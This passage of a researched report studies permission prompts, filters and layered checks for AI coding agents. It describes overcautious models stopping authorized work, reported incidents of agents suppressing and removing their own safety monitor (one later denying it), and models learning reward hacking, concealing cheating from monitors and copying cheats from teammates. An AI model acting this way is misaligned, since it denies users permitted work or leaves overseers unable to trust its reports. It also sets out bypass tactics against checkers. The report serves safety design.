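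Evidence from real use points the same way but is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, at the level of damage to a production system, occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users were not randomly assigned to the two modes, so the groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes production changes themselves.

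Users' self-reports are consistent with approval fatigue. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The share was 61% among people who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. It was 70% among people who knew of security or privacy problems with agents and 43% among those who did not. This last association remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents, so awareness of the risks does not seem to make people read prompts. These figures are not error rates, because approving a familiar, low-risk action without much thought can be reasonable.

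In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, and 33.6% admitted they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". About three-quarters said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Judging by Anthropic's testers, people may overestimate how much they catch by looking more closely.

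### Giving the reviewer more to go on

Some of these failures may be due to what the prompt displays. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A planted instruction makes the agent copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so the user sees no reason in the prompt to refuse.

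Hossain and colleagues divided 80 volunteers into four groups, each with a different display. Every volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them malicious.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The call, the user's original limits and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
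| The same facts, linked into a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. Organizing it better brought a further drop from 32.5% to 24.2%, but with only 20 people per group, this drop could be chance. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either of the fuller displays.

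Even with the shortest description, these volunteers refused 45% of the unsafe requests, far more than Anthropic's testers did. But the volunteers' only job was to judge requests, half of which were malicious, while a programmer rarely sees a dangerous command and is trying to finish something else. Careful reading also takes time, and at 33.2 seconds each, 50 prompts would take almost 28 minutes.

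### Models ask less often when they act

Pochampally's DelegationBench is a set of 156 scenarios that tests whether models involve the user when they should. Each scenario contains an instruction, some context and one proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. The core of the benchmark is 48 matched pairs that are meant to differ in only one feature: whether the user requested the action, how serious a mistake would be, whether the action is reversible, or whether it is visible to others. In one pair, the proposed action is the same calendar edit, but the user asks the agent to move a meeting in one scenario and only to look for conflicts in the other.

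The pairs show that a fixed rule can agree with human judges on most scenarios and still miss the detail that should decide the case. After seeing the benchmark, Pochampally wrote a crude rule that asks for permission or information whenever certain words appear. It matched the majority view of three human annotators on 69.1% of scenarios, more often than eight of the ten models. However, its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs (19%), while the models responded to the change in 46% to 71% of them.

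Models can also react to details that should not matter. Presenting the same decision in different but equivalent ways changed GPT-OSS-20B's rate of choosing to act by up to 52.5 percentage points, and Claude Opus 4.8's by at most 4.2. The wording of the instructions given to a model that checks actions can therefore matter as much as the choice of model.

All ten models asked the user less often when they had to act. Pochampally measured this by giving them 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out, with simulated tools and the option to ask a question at any time. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate of asking fell from 47.5% to 4.2%, and Gemini 3.6 Flash's fell from 40.0% to 6.7%.

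This affects where to place the check. A model used as a filter has the judging task, since it is shown a finished action and asked for a verdict. An agent that was given broad permissions at a gate and told to ask when in doubt has the other task. If the drop also occurs outside the benchmark, a designer who grants broad permissions beforehand shouldn't rely on the agent's caution to compensate for them.

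The study cannot show what caused the drop because the two settings differed in several ways at once. When carrying out a task, the models had to compose their own action without seeing the proposed one, answered in a different format and were told nothing about permission. They could also choose a milder action, but this probably explains little of the drop. Two reviewers checked a sample of calls to the expected tool and estimated that 94% and 96% of such calls did what the proposed action would have done. Finding the cause would require testing the other differences one at a time.

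### Models that stop authorized work

Models can also be too cautious. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of the same workflow, varying separately whether the task looked risky and whether it was permitted. Across 1,000 such workflows, GPT-5.5 behaved safely on 99.5% of the forbidden tasks that looked routine but completed only 28.7% of the authorized tasks that looked risky. The figures for Claude Opus 4.8 were 99.9% and 40.4%.

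The open model Qwen3.8-27B completed 37.1% of the risky-looking authorized tasks, while an "uncensored" version completed 90.2%, so lack of skill doesn't explain most of the unfinished work. But the uncensored version behaved safely on only 66.4% of the routine-looking forbidden tasks, compared with 97.4% for the original.

Adding a filter to an overcautious agent does not help, because a veto cannot restart work the agent has refused to do. When Yang and colleagues added GuardAgent, which writes code to check tool calls, GPT-5.5 completed only 18.2% of the risky-looking authorized tasks. They had more success with a small model that corrected the agent's reasoning before it chose each action. This model is neither a gate nor a filter, because it changes how the agent plans. With it, completion rose to 57.8% and safety on the routine-looking forbidden tasks stayed at 99.5%, but safety across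 all tasks fell from 99.4% to 95.5%.

*SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) found similar overcaution in models that only judged proposed actions. It tested 30 combinations of model and reasoning setting on 106 workplace scenarios, each with a request, a proposed action and the available evidence. The models wrongly held up authorized work 28.1% of the time but wrongly allowed unsafe work only 1.0% of the time. Larger models and longer reasoning did not reliably help, and the most accurate combination was the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with minimal reasoning.

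Some scenarios recreated well-known failures, and others reversed the evidence. In one, an agent was about to send debt notices to 12,400 benefit recipients using a method that a legal review had found unlawful. All 30 combinations correctly stopped it. In the reversed case, the agent had one notice to send and signed confirmation of the legal basis, the person's eligibility and due process, but 24 of the 30 combinations still stopped it.

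Over the whole set, the models were right on 98.5% of the known failures and 63.8% of the reversed cases. That gap of almost 35 points shrinks to about 4 when the answers are scored against the majority labels of three human raters, so the claim that models react to famous incidents instead of the evidence is weak. The claim that models are overcautious in general is better supported, because the share of authorized work they wrongly held rises to 41.1% under the same labels. The scenarios were short written descriptions and no tools ran, so these percentages are not estimates for a working product.

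Pochampally's results are compatible with these two studies. The actions in DelegationBench were benign, and often the only doubt was whether the user had given permission. The other two benchmarks included authorized work that looked dangerous. Models may respond more to signs of danger than to a lack of permission, at least while they are carrying out a task. Models did stop most of the forbidden tasks that looked routine in *AgentBoundary*, but those were disguised versions of harmful tasks, so a model could still have recognized the harm.

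### How far written rules go

The models did much better when a written policy stated when to ask. Pochampally gave three of them 96 invented cases with explicit rules. One policy let an agent reschedule a meeting if every attendee was an employee and the meeting was not in a protected time slot. The models' balanced accuracy, which averages their accuracy on cases where they should act and cases where they should ask, ranged from 97.3% to 100%. In a separate test with standing policies, models from five families acted without a required approval in only 2 of 600 cases. The models in both tests had to make the tool calls themselves, so carrying out a task does not in itself stop a model from asking.

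Ordinary software could apply the calendar rule without error if it received the attendees' status and the time slot as separate fields. A model is useful when those facts must be extracted from prose. The three models were still 97.0% to 98.8% accurate when Pochampally reworded the facts.

Somebody has to write the policy before the agent acts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested whether users are better protected when they write it themselves. The study had 113 participants who did not work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task, such as posting publicly that the user was travelling. One group approved or refused each action. For another group, a model allowed 8 actions and referred the other 10 to the user, including all 7 that went too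 far. The last group set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending or publishing, deleting and reading private information.

People who judged every action blocked 59.6% of overreaching actions, compared with 53.9% in the group with the model and about 40% in the group that set its own rules. The last group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, so only 18.6% of the rules allowed or blocked actions without asking. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in that group, users had approved 133 when the agent asked. For private information, "never" would have blocked every overreaching action without stopping any required one, but only 10 of the 35 people chose it, and nobody could have known this when setting the rule.

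The four categories were very broad, and narrower ones might have produced firmer rules. The groups also differed in ways other than who wrote the rules. Overreach is not always harmful. In the group that judged every action, 30 of 34 people approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, a step many travellers would welcome. A user who approves an extra step may have decided to extend the task.

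Yan's results also cast doubt on the idea that fewer prompts make people more careful. The model picked out every overreaching action and reduced the number of prompts users saw from 18 to 10, but users still approved 46.1% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40.3% in the group that saw every prompt. The session took only about 11 minutes, which may have been too short for approval fatigue to build up.

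Another weakness of plain-language rules is that something has to decide which actions they cover. Yan's prototype used a model to sort tools into categories from their names and descriptions. In a simulation of "never" rules, it failed to stop 14% of the tools that a rule should have blocked and stopped 4% that it should not have.

Rules written in advance seem most practical for a few firm limits. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 61.7% of respondents said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% said they would never let it run commands with full administrator rights. People may not keep to these stated intentions when an agent asks for permission in the middle of a job. A fixed rule removes the need to decide again.

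### Matching the checker to the point

Before planning, a fixed rule suits limits that apply whatever the agent later plans, such as a ban on administrator commands. People are useful at this stage mainly because they know what they want. Wu and colleagues suggest that agents confirm the goal and scope before they start, and 57% of their respondents wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous. This fits the finding that misunderstood tasks were the most common reason for stepping in. However, the survey did not test whether confirming the goal prevents harm.

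A person can also review a finished plan well, especially to judge whether the agent has understood the task. It is unknown whether people can find danger in a plan. Testing this would require inserting a harmful step into a plan, as Anthropic did with its permission prompts, and counting how many reviewers notice. In the meantime, a model could check the plan for danger, since a user who approves the general approach may not examine every step.

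For single actions, rules can decide cases that depend on clear facts, such as an amount or a recipient. For the rest, a model is a better first reviewer than a person who sees hundreds of prompts. In an automated test by Hossain and colleagues, a monitor compared each action with the user's limits and the history of the files involved. With one agent, the monitor reduced malicious runs that ended in harm from 52 of 120 to 6, while completed harmless tasks fell from 104 to 100. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending people only the cases where the monitor lacks evidence, with a clear statement of what is missing.

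People also have to correct false blocks, because models often stop work that users have authorized. A user may be poor at spotting a dangerous command but can usually say whether they asked for it. Relying on people is still risky, since in Yan's experiment they approved many of the actions that the model had correctly referred to them. The firmest limits should therefore not depend on a single click. Anthropic's checker, for example, is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to send them must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

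## How can gates and filters be gamed?

A check that performs well in a test can become much less effective in use, because people and agents adapt to whatever stops them. Factory workers have done this for decades, usually to get their jobs done rather than to cause harm.

### Workers and users who switch checks off

*Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) reports a survey of 940 German safety experts on how often workers disable the protective devices on metalworking machines. On average, the experts estimated that workers had permanently disabled 14% of devices and temporarily disabled another 23%. Inspectors also analysed 202 cases. Disabling a device often let workers work faster or watch the process more closely, and many faced no consequences. On some machines, workers had to disable a device to use certain operating modes. Workers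 also rated the added danger much lower than the inspectors did.

DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a later survey, from 2020 to 2022, of 839 people, mostly safety professionals. They estimated that people had defeated the safeguards on 27.2% of machines, including 10% permanently. The estimate for wood and metal companies was 39.6%, about the same as the 37% from 2006. The two surveys don't establish a trend, because both rely on estimates and one counted devices while the other counted machines. A quarter of the respondents knew of an accident caused by a defeated safeguard. According to EUROGIP's *GERMANY: handling of machine safety devices in question* (2022), such tampering causes an estimated 10,000 injuries a year in Germany.

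How often people defeat a safeguard seems to depend on how much it gets in their way. In the DGUV survey, 45.4% of respondents said that people frequently or permanently defeat movable guards, such as interlocked doors. For light barriers and similar devices, which hinder work less, the figure was 14.9%. Respondents most often named troubleshooting as the task that leads people to defeat safeguards (63.3%), and troubleshooting often requires watching the machine move. They estimated that safeguards were defeated on 33% of machines where managers tolerated the practice, compared with 22.9% elsewhere.

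A 2007 amendment to ISO's interlock standard, ISO 14119, blamed the defeat of interlocks mainly on shortcomings in machine design. It recommends removing the reason to defeat them, for example by adding an operating mode in which a worker can do the job safely. Pilz's *Stop manipulation* (2020), a poster based on the standard, has designers list every task and ask whether workers can do it with the safeguard in place, and what they would gain by bypassing it. If an incentive remains, the designer makes defeat harder, and can do so by putting the switch out of reach, having it respond only to a matching coded part, or having the control system check for a signal that never changes. The 2024 edition of the standard still devotes a clause to minimizing the motivation to defeat interlocks.

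Users of coding agents behave much like these workers. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt. Some rules were narrow, but 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

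A user who writes too broad an allow rule at the gate also disables the filter behind it. Auto mode suspends the broadest rules, and users have much less reason to write them because most routine work no longer needs manual approval. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing engineers to bypass permissions altogether. After that, about 10% of Gusto's sessions included a blocked action, so the filter was not approving everything. Anthropic does not report how much bypassing fell.

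### Requests worded to pass

A gate that accepts or refuses tasks relies heavily on what the requester writes, and the requester may misstate the fact that matters. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete "my old branches", but several of them belong to colleagues, which the request doesn't reveal. A filter receives the branch names and can look up who created them, so it doesn't have to rely on the user's claim of ownership. In the household-robot benchmark, miss rates also varied less between disguises when the check came after planning.

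Users can also game a check on the finished plan. The planner has read the user's request and may treat a false claim in it as fact. If the user says that colleagues have agreed to a deletion, for example, the repository's records may not confirm or refute it. A user can also split a harmful job into several requests, each with a plan that looks harmless on its own.

The best remedy is to judge an action by its effects and by facts that neither the requester nor the planner supplied. Anthropic instructs its checker to do this. For example, if an agent writes a script and then runs it, the checker assesses the script's contents as well as the command that starts it.

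To test the value of outside facts, Anthropic worked with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, which inserted artificial attacks into recorded coding sessions. Anthropic then gave its checker more information about the environment, such as whether a repository was public. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never received, the improved checker caught about half of those it had previously missed, but it also missed about 2% of those it had caught before. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so 7% is not an estimate for ordinary use. The attacks were also in the agent's work rather than in users' requests, but a fact about the repository is equally useful against a misleading request.

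### Permission read into vague words

Even without an attacker, an agent can exceed its authority by treating vague consent as permission, and a checker can make the same mistake. Most of the misses Anthropic examined were of this kind. For example, its checker could assume that consent to an earlier, similar action covered a new one.

This is hard to fix because the reasoning in the checker's second stage allows much more legitimate work but also lets through some actions that the quick first stage would have stopped. Adding the second stage reduced false blocks on ordinary traffic from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it raised the share of missed actions in Anthropic's set of real overeager actions from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic tried rewording the checker's instructions and found no fix that was worth its drawbacks.

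*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) describes two incidents in which agents considered whether to preserve a safety monitor, then took routine instructions as permission to weaken it. *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) gives a fuller account.

In the first incident, a researcher asked an agent to collect employee feedback from Slack and told it not to post there while searching. The agent decided that this rule did not cover automatic safety alerts, and its helper agent warned against silencing them. But the main agent then reversed its decision and had the alerts suppressed. The monitor kept recording problems, but nobody received a warning.

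In the second case, a user asked the main agent to copy part of a system from reference code. Another agent had already told it never to disable the monitor. When the main agent delegated the job to a subagent, it changed this requirement to monitoring "as appropriate" to the reference code, and both the main agent and the subagent took that as permission to drop the monitor. The main agent later denied removing it.

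Both limits existed only as text that the agents could reinterpret. In the second case, the main agent had already weakened the instruction, so a filter on the helper's work would have needed the original wording.

OpenAI has since given Auto-Review, the filter its staff use with coding agents, specific instructions to block attempts to disable monitoring. It also plans to require a documented safety argument for the monitoring of each category of workload, and to automatically terminate any workload that does not meet this requirement. An agent cannot loosen the requirement by paraphrasing it. OpenAI has no satisfying explanation for either incident and does not know whether the agents failed to understand why monitoring mattered or tended to evade it.

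### Optimizing against the checker

Training can make a planner better at satisfying a filter without making it safer. Suppose an honest solution to a coding task earns an average reward of 0.6 and a cheat earns 1.0, minus a penalty of 0.5 if the filter detects it. If the filter detects a share d of cheats, cheating earns an average of

1 − 0.5 × d

The expected reward for cheating is below the 0.6 for honest planning only when d, the chance that the filter catches the cheat, is above 0.8. A filter that catches 90% of the planner's usual cheats therefore gives honest plans the higher expected reward. But if the planner finds a kind of cheat that the filter catches only half the time, the expected reward for that cheat is 0.75, and training will reinforce it.

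This is an example of Goodhart's law, which *Evasive Intelligence* (2026) states as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The filter's verdict was a good measure of honesty until it became a training target.

Experiments show the same effect. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), researchers penalized models whenever a monitor detected **reward hacking** (earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading). One monitor was a language model, and others were small classifiers that read the trained model's internal activity. The models consistently learned to cheat anyway, and their responses changed in ways that made the monitors less accurate. Simulated monitors with lower accuracy worked better when their errors were uncorrelated. A planner can learn to exploit an error that a filter always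 makes, but not one that occurs at random.

Hiding the planner's reasoning from the filter keeps the planner from using that reasoning to persuade the filter, but it doesn't solve this problem. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports that earlier studies found models learned to conceal cheating whether training penalized their written reasoning or only their final actions.

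The usual advice is to keep the checker's verdicts out of training. thezvi's *The Most Forbidden Technique* argues that developers who train on the signal they use to detect misbehaviour will soon be unable to detect it. Developers have broken this rule by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticizes Anthropic for training on its models' chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI made a similar mistake and concluded that it probably had no substantial effect. An outside review, Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, said that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern.

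An agent trained with a shield can't learn to game it as long as the shield's model of the environment is right, because the agent can then satisfy the shield only by being safe. There is no such guarantee when a language model judges shell commands. The model can misjudge whether a command is safe, and the agent can learn during training to exploit those errors.

Repeated attempts can have a similar effect without any training. If a filter misses a share m of harmful proposals and an agent makes n independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is

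1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

If a filter misses 7% of harmful attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is about 20% after three attempts and 77% after twenty. These figures assume that attempts are independent, which real ones are not, and that the agent keeps pushing for a harmful result, though many agents choose something safer after a denial. Auto mode's limit of three consecutive denials therefore matters, and its limit of twenty per session is much weaker protection.

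OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* is stricter and tells developers not to retry a blocked workflow until someone has compared the agent's actions with the intended work. This monitoring can stop an agent after an action has finished, so it is not strictly a filter, but the same reason for limiting retries applies. The drawback is that a person must review every false alarm.

A gate avoids Goodhart's law only if it withholds something, such as an account on a shared server, instead of making a judgment. An agent without the account has no judgment to game, although it may look for a way around the barrier. If a gate judges requests, people can learn which wording passes, and so can agents that write instructions for other agents. Reviews of whole models have the same weakness. If a developer keeps adjusting a model until it passes the tests, the results become less informative about how it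 will behave elsewhere.

### Cheats that spread between agents

Vaid's own experiments show that a filter's verdict can influence agents other than the one it judged. Vaid gave the agents programming problems in which one visible test had a wrong expected answer, so every correct solution failed it. He told them not to work around the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway. Most of the 17 experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

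When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' submissions, and software labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work.

Rejecting a cheat left the working method visible to other agents and gave limited protection against copying. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record (34%) also cheated. The rejected cheats may not have caused the others, because in a separate team experiment 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty, after reading that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.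 The audit result is better evidence that agents copy cheats that a checker has rejected.

The faulty test in effect acted as a filter that blocked all honest work. When the record showed six honest teammates failing and no cheats to copy, 14% of agents cheated, compared with none when the record was empty. Agents were allowed to report the test instead. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, while seeing a single accepted cheat led GPT-4.1 to cheat in 86% of cases. Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model more prone to copying than an OpenAI model, so the ranking may depend on the setting. Adding a note that the test was faulty reduced copying from 86% to 44% for GPT-4.1, but only from 95% to 81% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

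The timing of a correction also matters. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record had not labelled the cheat, but 82% did if the record had already labelled it as accepted. Vaid therefore recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. Agents cannot aim directly at tests they cannot read, but repeated verdicts could gradually reveal what the tests require. Hidden tests therefore need a limit on attempts too.

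Starting the next task with a fresh agent may also help. On a second problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, respectively.

The rates may not apply to other work, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and all the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test. No one has tested whether deleting rejected cheats from the shared record would stop them from spreading. Deleting them would add a gate after the filter, because it would limit what the next agent can read before it plans.

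## How much protection does using both add?

When either check can block, a harmful task gets through only if both miss it. Suppose a gate before planning misses 30% of harmful tasks and a filter on finished plans misses 20%. If their errors are independent, the filter also misses 20% of what the gate lets through, so 0.30 × 0.20 = 6% of harmful tasks get past both.

Often the errors are not independent, because a case that fools one checker tends to fool another. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two checks on the same case. If the checks have miss rates m₁ and m₂, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that gets past both is

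m₁m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

With a correlation of 0.5, this comes to 0.06 + 0.5 × 0.183 ≈ 15%. The filter then misses half of what the gate lets through, although it misses only 20% of harmful tasks overall. If the gate misses everything that the filter misses, 20% gets past both and the gate adds no protection. (The correlation is then 0.76, the highest possible for these two miss rates.)

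These figures assume that the gate can detect something harmful in the request. A gate that only accepts or refuses tasks lets harmless requests through, even if they lead to harmful plans. If half of all harm comes from such requests and the two checks make independent errors, 0.5 × 6% + 0.5 × 20% = 13% of harm gets past both.

### False blocks add up

A harmless task has to pass both checks. If the gate wrongly stops 3% of harmless tasks, the filter wrongly stops 5%, and their errors are independent, together they stop 1 − 0.97 × 0.95 ≈ 7.9%. Overlap lowers this total, to 5% if the filter would also stop every harmless task that the gate stops.

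Suppose 10 of 1,000 tasks are harmful. The filter alone lets 2 of them through and stops about 50 harmless tasks. Adding the gate reduces the harmful tasks that get through to 0.6 on average and raises the harmless tasks stopped to about 78. That is about 20 more harmless tasks stopped for each additional harmful one. If the gate's and filter's misses have a correlation of 0.5, that number rises to about 58, because the gate catches fewer of the harmful tasks that the filter misses.

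Checks can also interact in ways that this arithmetic leaves out. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an old open chat model, and sent it 100 harmless prompts. When they tested the safeguards one at a time, 60 prompts were refused by at least one. All seven together refused 83, including 23 that none had refused alone. Two of the safeguards change the prompt the model receives, so together they can cause refusals that neither causes alone. With the strongest safeguard removed, the other six also let through more attacks aimed at the whole system than their separate results predicted (57% rather than 47%).

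### When both checks must agree

A system can instead block only when both checks object. With the same error rates and independent errors, false blocks fall to 0.03 × 0.05 = 0.15%, but misses rise to 1 − 0.70 × 0.80 = 44%.

In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier's second stage can release an action that the first stage flagged, but it can't block one that the first stage allowed. Adding the second stage therefore cut false blocks from 8.5% to 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, but raised misses from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real overeager actions.

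These rates imply that the second stage released about 95% of the harmless calls the first had flagged, and about 11% of the harmful ones. It therefore distinguishes harmless from harmful calls well, but every harmful call it releases adds to those the first stage missed.

A miss rate of 17% on 52 actions means nine misses, and the true rate for similar actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The second stage can only add misses, but the estimate of how many it adds depends on five or six actions. In a larger test with 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, the miss rate also rose, from 1.8% to 5.7%. An employee had refused each of the 52 actions or somebody had flagged it later, so the sample excludes harmful actions that nobody noticed. The classifier may find those harder to catch too.

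### Common-cause failure

Safety engineers have studied overlapping failures since the 1970s. The functional safety standard IEC 61508 defines a common-cause failure as one in which one or more events make separate channels of a system fail together. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, divide the cause into a root cause and a coupling factor, which exposes several components to that root cause. For example, if two pressure sensors measure through the same opening in a pipe and solids plug it, both sensors fail. The plug is the root cause, and the shared opening is the coupling factor.

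Their list of coupling factors includes the same design, software, procedures and staff. Similarly, an AI gate and filter may run on the same model, rely on the same summary of the user's request, or apply the same written policy. If that policy never mentions remote branches, neither check has a rule against deleting them.

The usual way to calculate the effect is the beta-factor model, in which β is the share of a component's failures that come from a shared cause. For two identical components, either of which is enough to keep the system safe, the average probability that both have failed when needed is approximately

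[(1 − β)λτ]² / 3 + βλτ / 2

where λ is the rate of dangerous failures that go unnoticed until the next test, and τ is the time between tests. If λτ = 0.02, a single component is out of action 1% of the time. Two components without shared causes are both out of action 0.013% of the time. With β = 10%, the figure is 0.11%, about eight times as high, and shared causes account for 90% of it. Making each component a little more reliable then helps much less than removing a shared cause.

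A 37-question checklist in IEC 61508 gives a β between 1% and 10% for sensors and for final elements such as valves. Values based on field experience have been higher. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and suggested values of 11% to 20%, where an earlier industry handbook had 5% to 7%. So engineers had overestimated how independent their equipment was, even in an industry that routinely plans for shared causes.

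### How often AI checkers miss the same cases

The household-robot benchmark by Wang and colleagues doesn't report results for a gate and a filter running together, so their combined miss rate can only be estimated as a range. Llama Guard missed 40.0% as a gate and 44.4% as a filter, so the two would both miss about 18% if their errors were independent and 40% if the errors overlapped completely. An attacker could get through more often by rewriting requests in innocent wording, the most effective disguise against the gate. These rewrites got past the gate 67.2% of the time and the filter 48.5% of the time, so about 33% would get past both even if the errors were independent.

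The best measurement of overlap comes from a study that tested only filters. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) ran several checkers on 560 proposed agent actions that should all have been blocked. One checker was a set of 174 text-matching rules, and the others were language models acting as judges.

| Pair of checkers | Missed by each alone | Expected if independent | Missed by both |
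|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Nearly half of each model's misses were also misses by the other. Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

where g is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates. For the two models, n = ln 0.052 / ln 0.105 ≈ 1.3, so the second model added about a third of a layer. The rules and the model together were worth about two full layers.

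All the checkers read the text of the same actions, so the difference in mechanism probably explains most of the contrast. A rule that matches text doesn't misjudge a user's intentions because it doesn't assess them, but it can miss actions it wasn't written to cover. The rules missed 52.9% of a separate set of actions involving cloud services and other areas they did not target. On another team's collection, where every checker missed most cases, pairs of rules and models were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. Yang does not claim to have established independence, and no attacker adapted to the checkers, as a real one could.

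Improving one checker doesn't always improve the pair. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the rule set's own miss rate fell by a fifth under a stricter count that doesn't treat referring an action to a person as stopping it. But the new rules caught nothing that a panel of three models had missed.

Choosing a second model from another company helps less than one might expect. A judge from DeepSeek shared about as many errors with the Claude and OpenAI judges as the Claude judges shared among themselves. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) also found that judges from different providers are about as correlated as judges from the same one. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap between models with the same developer or base architecture, so a different provider may help on some tasks. It also found more overlap between more accurate models. *Great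 Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend, which suggests the problem may grow as models improve.

Using a different type of learned checker may not solve the problem either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), specialized decision models and language models made errors in the same places, and passing cases from one kind to the other helped little. One reason may be that some cases are hard for any checker that judges meaning. Yang attributes between 32% and 62% of the models' excess shared misses to difficulty, depending on how difficulty is measured.

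The planner can share these weaknesses. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) checked seven AI safety methods against seven conditions that might make them fail. They conclude that three methods that fit easily into current training share almost all of their failure conditions. Six of the seven methods are vulnerable if a model behaves well in training but generalizes badly to new situations. Dung and Mai call their theoretical analysis exploratory, but it gives a reason to worry about a planner and a checker trained in the same way. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail in one of every ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but in 10% of cases if they always failed together.

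### Giving the checks different inputs

Using a gate and a filter has an advantage over using two filters, because a disguise that works on the request may not work on the plan. Designers can lose this advantage by telling the filter that the gate has approved the task, since the filter may then treat a mistaken approval as evidence that the task is permitted.

Auto mode separates inputs in a similar way. Its classifier never receives tool results, but another check scans them for planted instructions and warns the agent. An attack therefore succeeds only if the planted text gets past the scan and takes over the agent, and the classifier, which never receives that text, allows the resulting action.

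It is hard to tell from tests how much protection using both adds. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attack attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models without those safeguards was only 0.09%, which left almost nothing for the additional checks to stop. The evaluation is more informative about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because the Auto-review filter reduced the attack success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. The filter therefore missed about 31% of the attacks that the model had failed to resist. A designer needs this figure rather than the filter's miss rate on all attacks, which includes many that would have failed anyway.

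Better evidence for giving the two checks different inputs comes from Anthropic's work on blocking dangerous answers about weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared classifiers that read a conversation's text with a linear probe, a simple calculation on the answering model's internal activity. Although all were trained on the same kind of data, the probe's scores were less correlated with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores were with each other. Combining the probe with a small text classifier stopped more attacks than combining two text classifiers, and used less computation.

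### When separate inputs lose information

The gate and the filter can also be too separate, as the history of the same system shows. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the original design, in which one classifier acted as a gate by reading the user's prompt and another acted as a filter by reading the model's answer. On 5,000 real conversations, the system increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%.

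Attackers found that they could scatter a harmful request through harmless-looking material and have the model answer in coded language. One classifier checked only the prompt and the other only the answer, and both texts looked innocent on their own.

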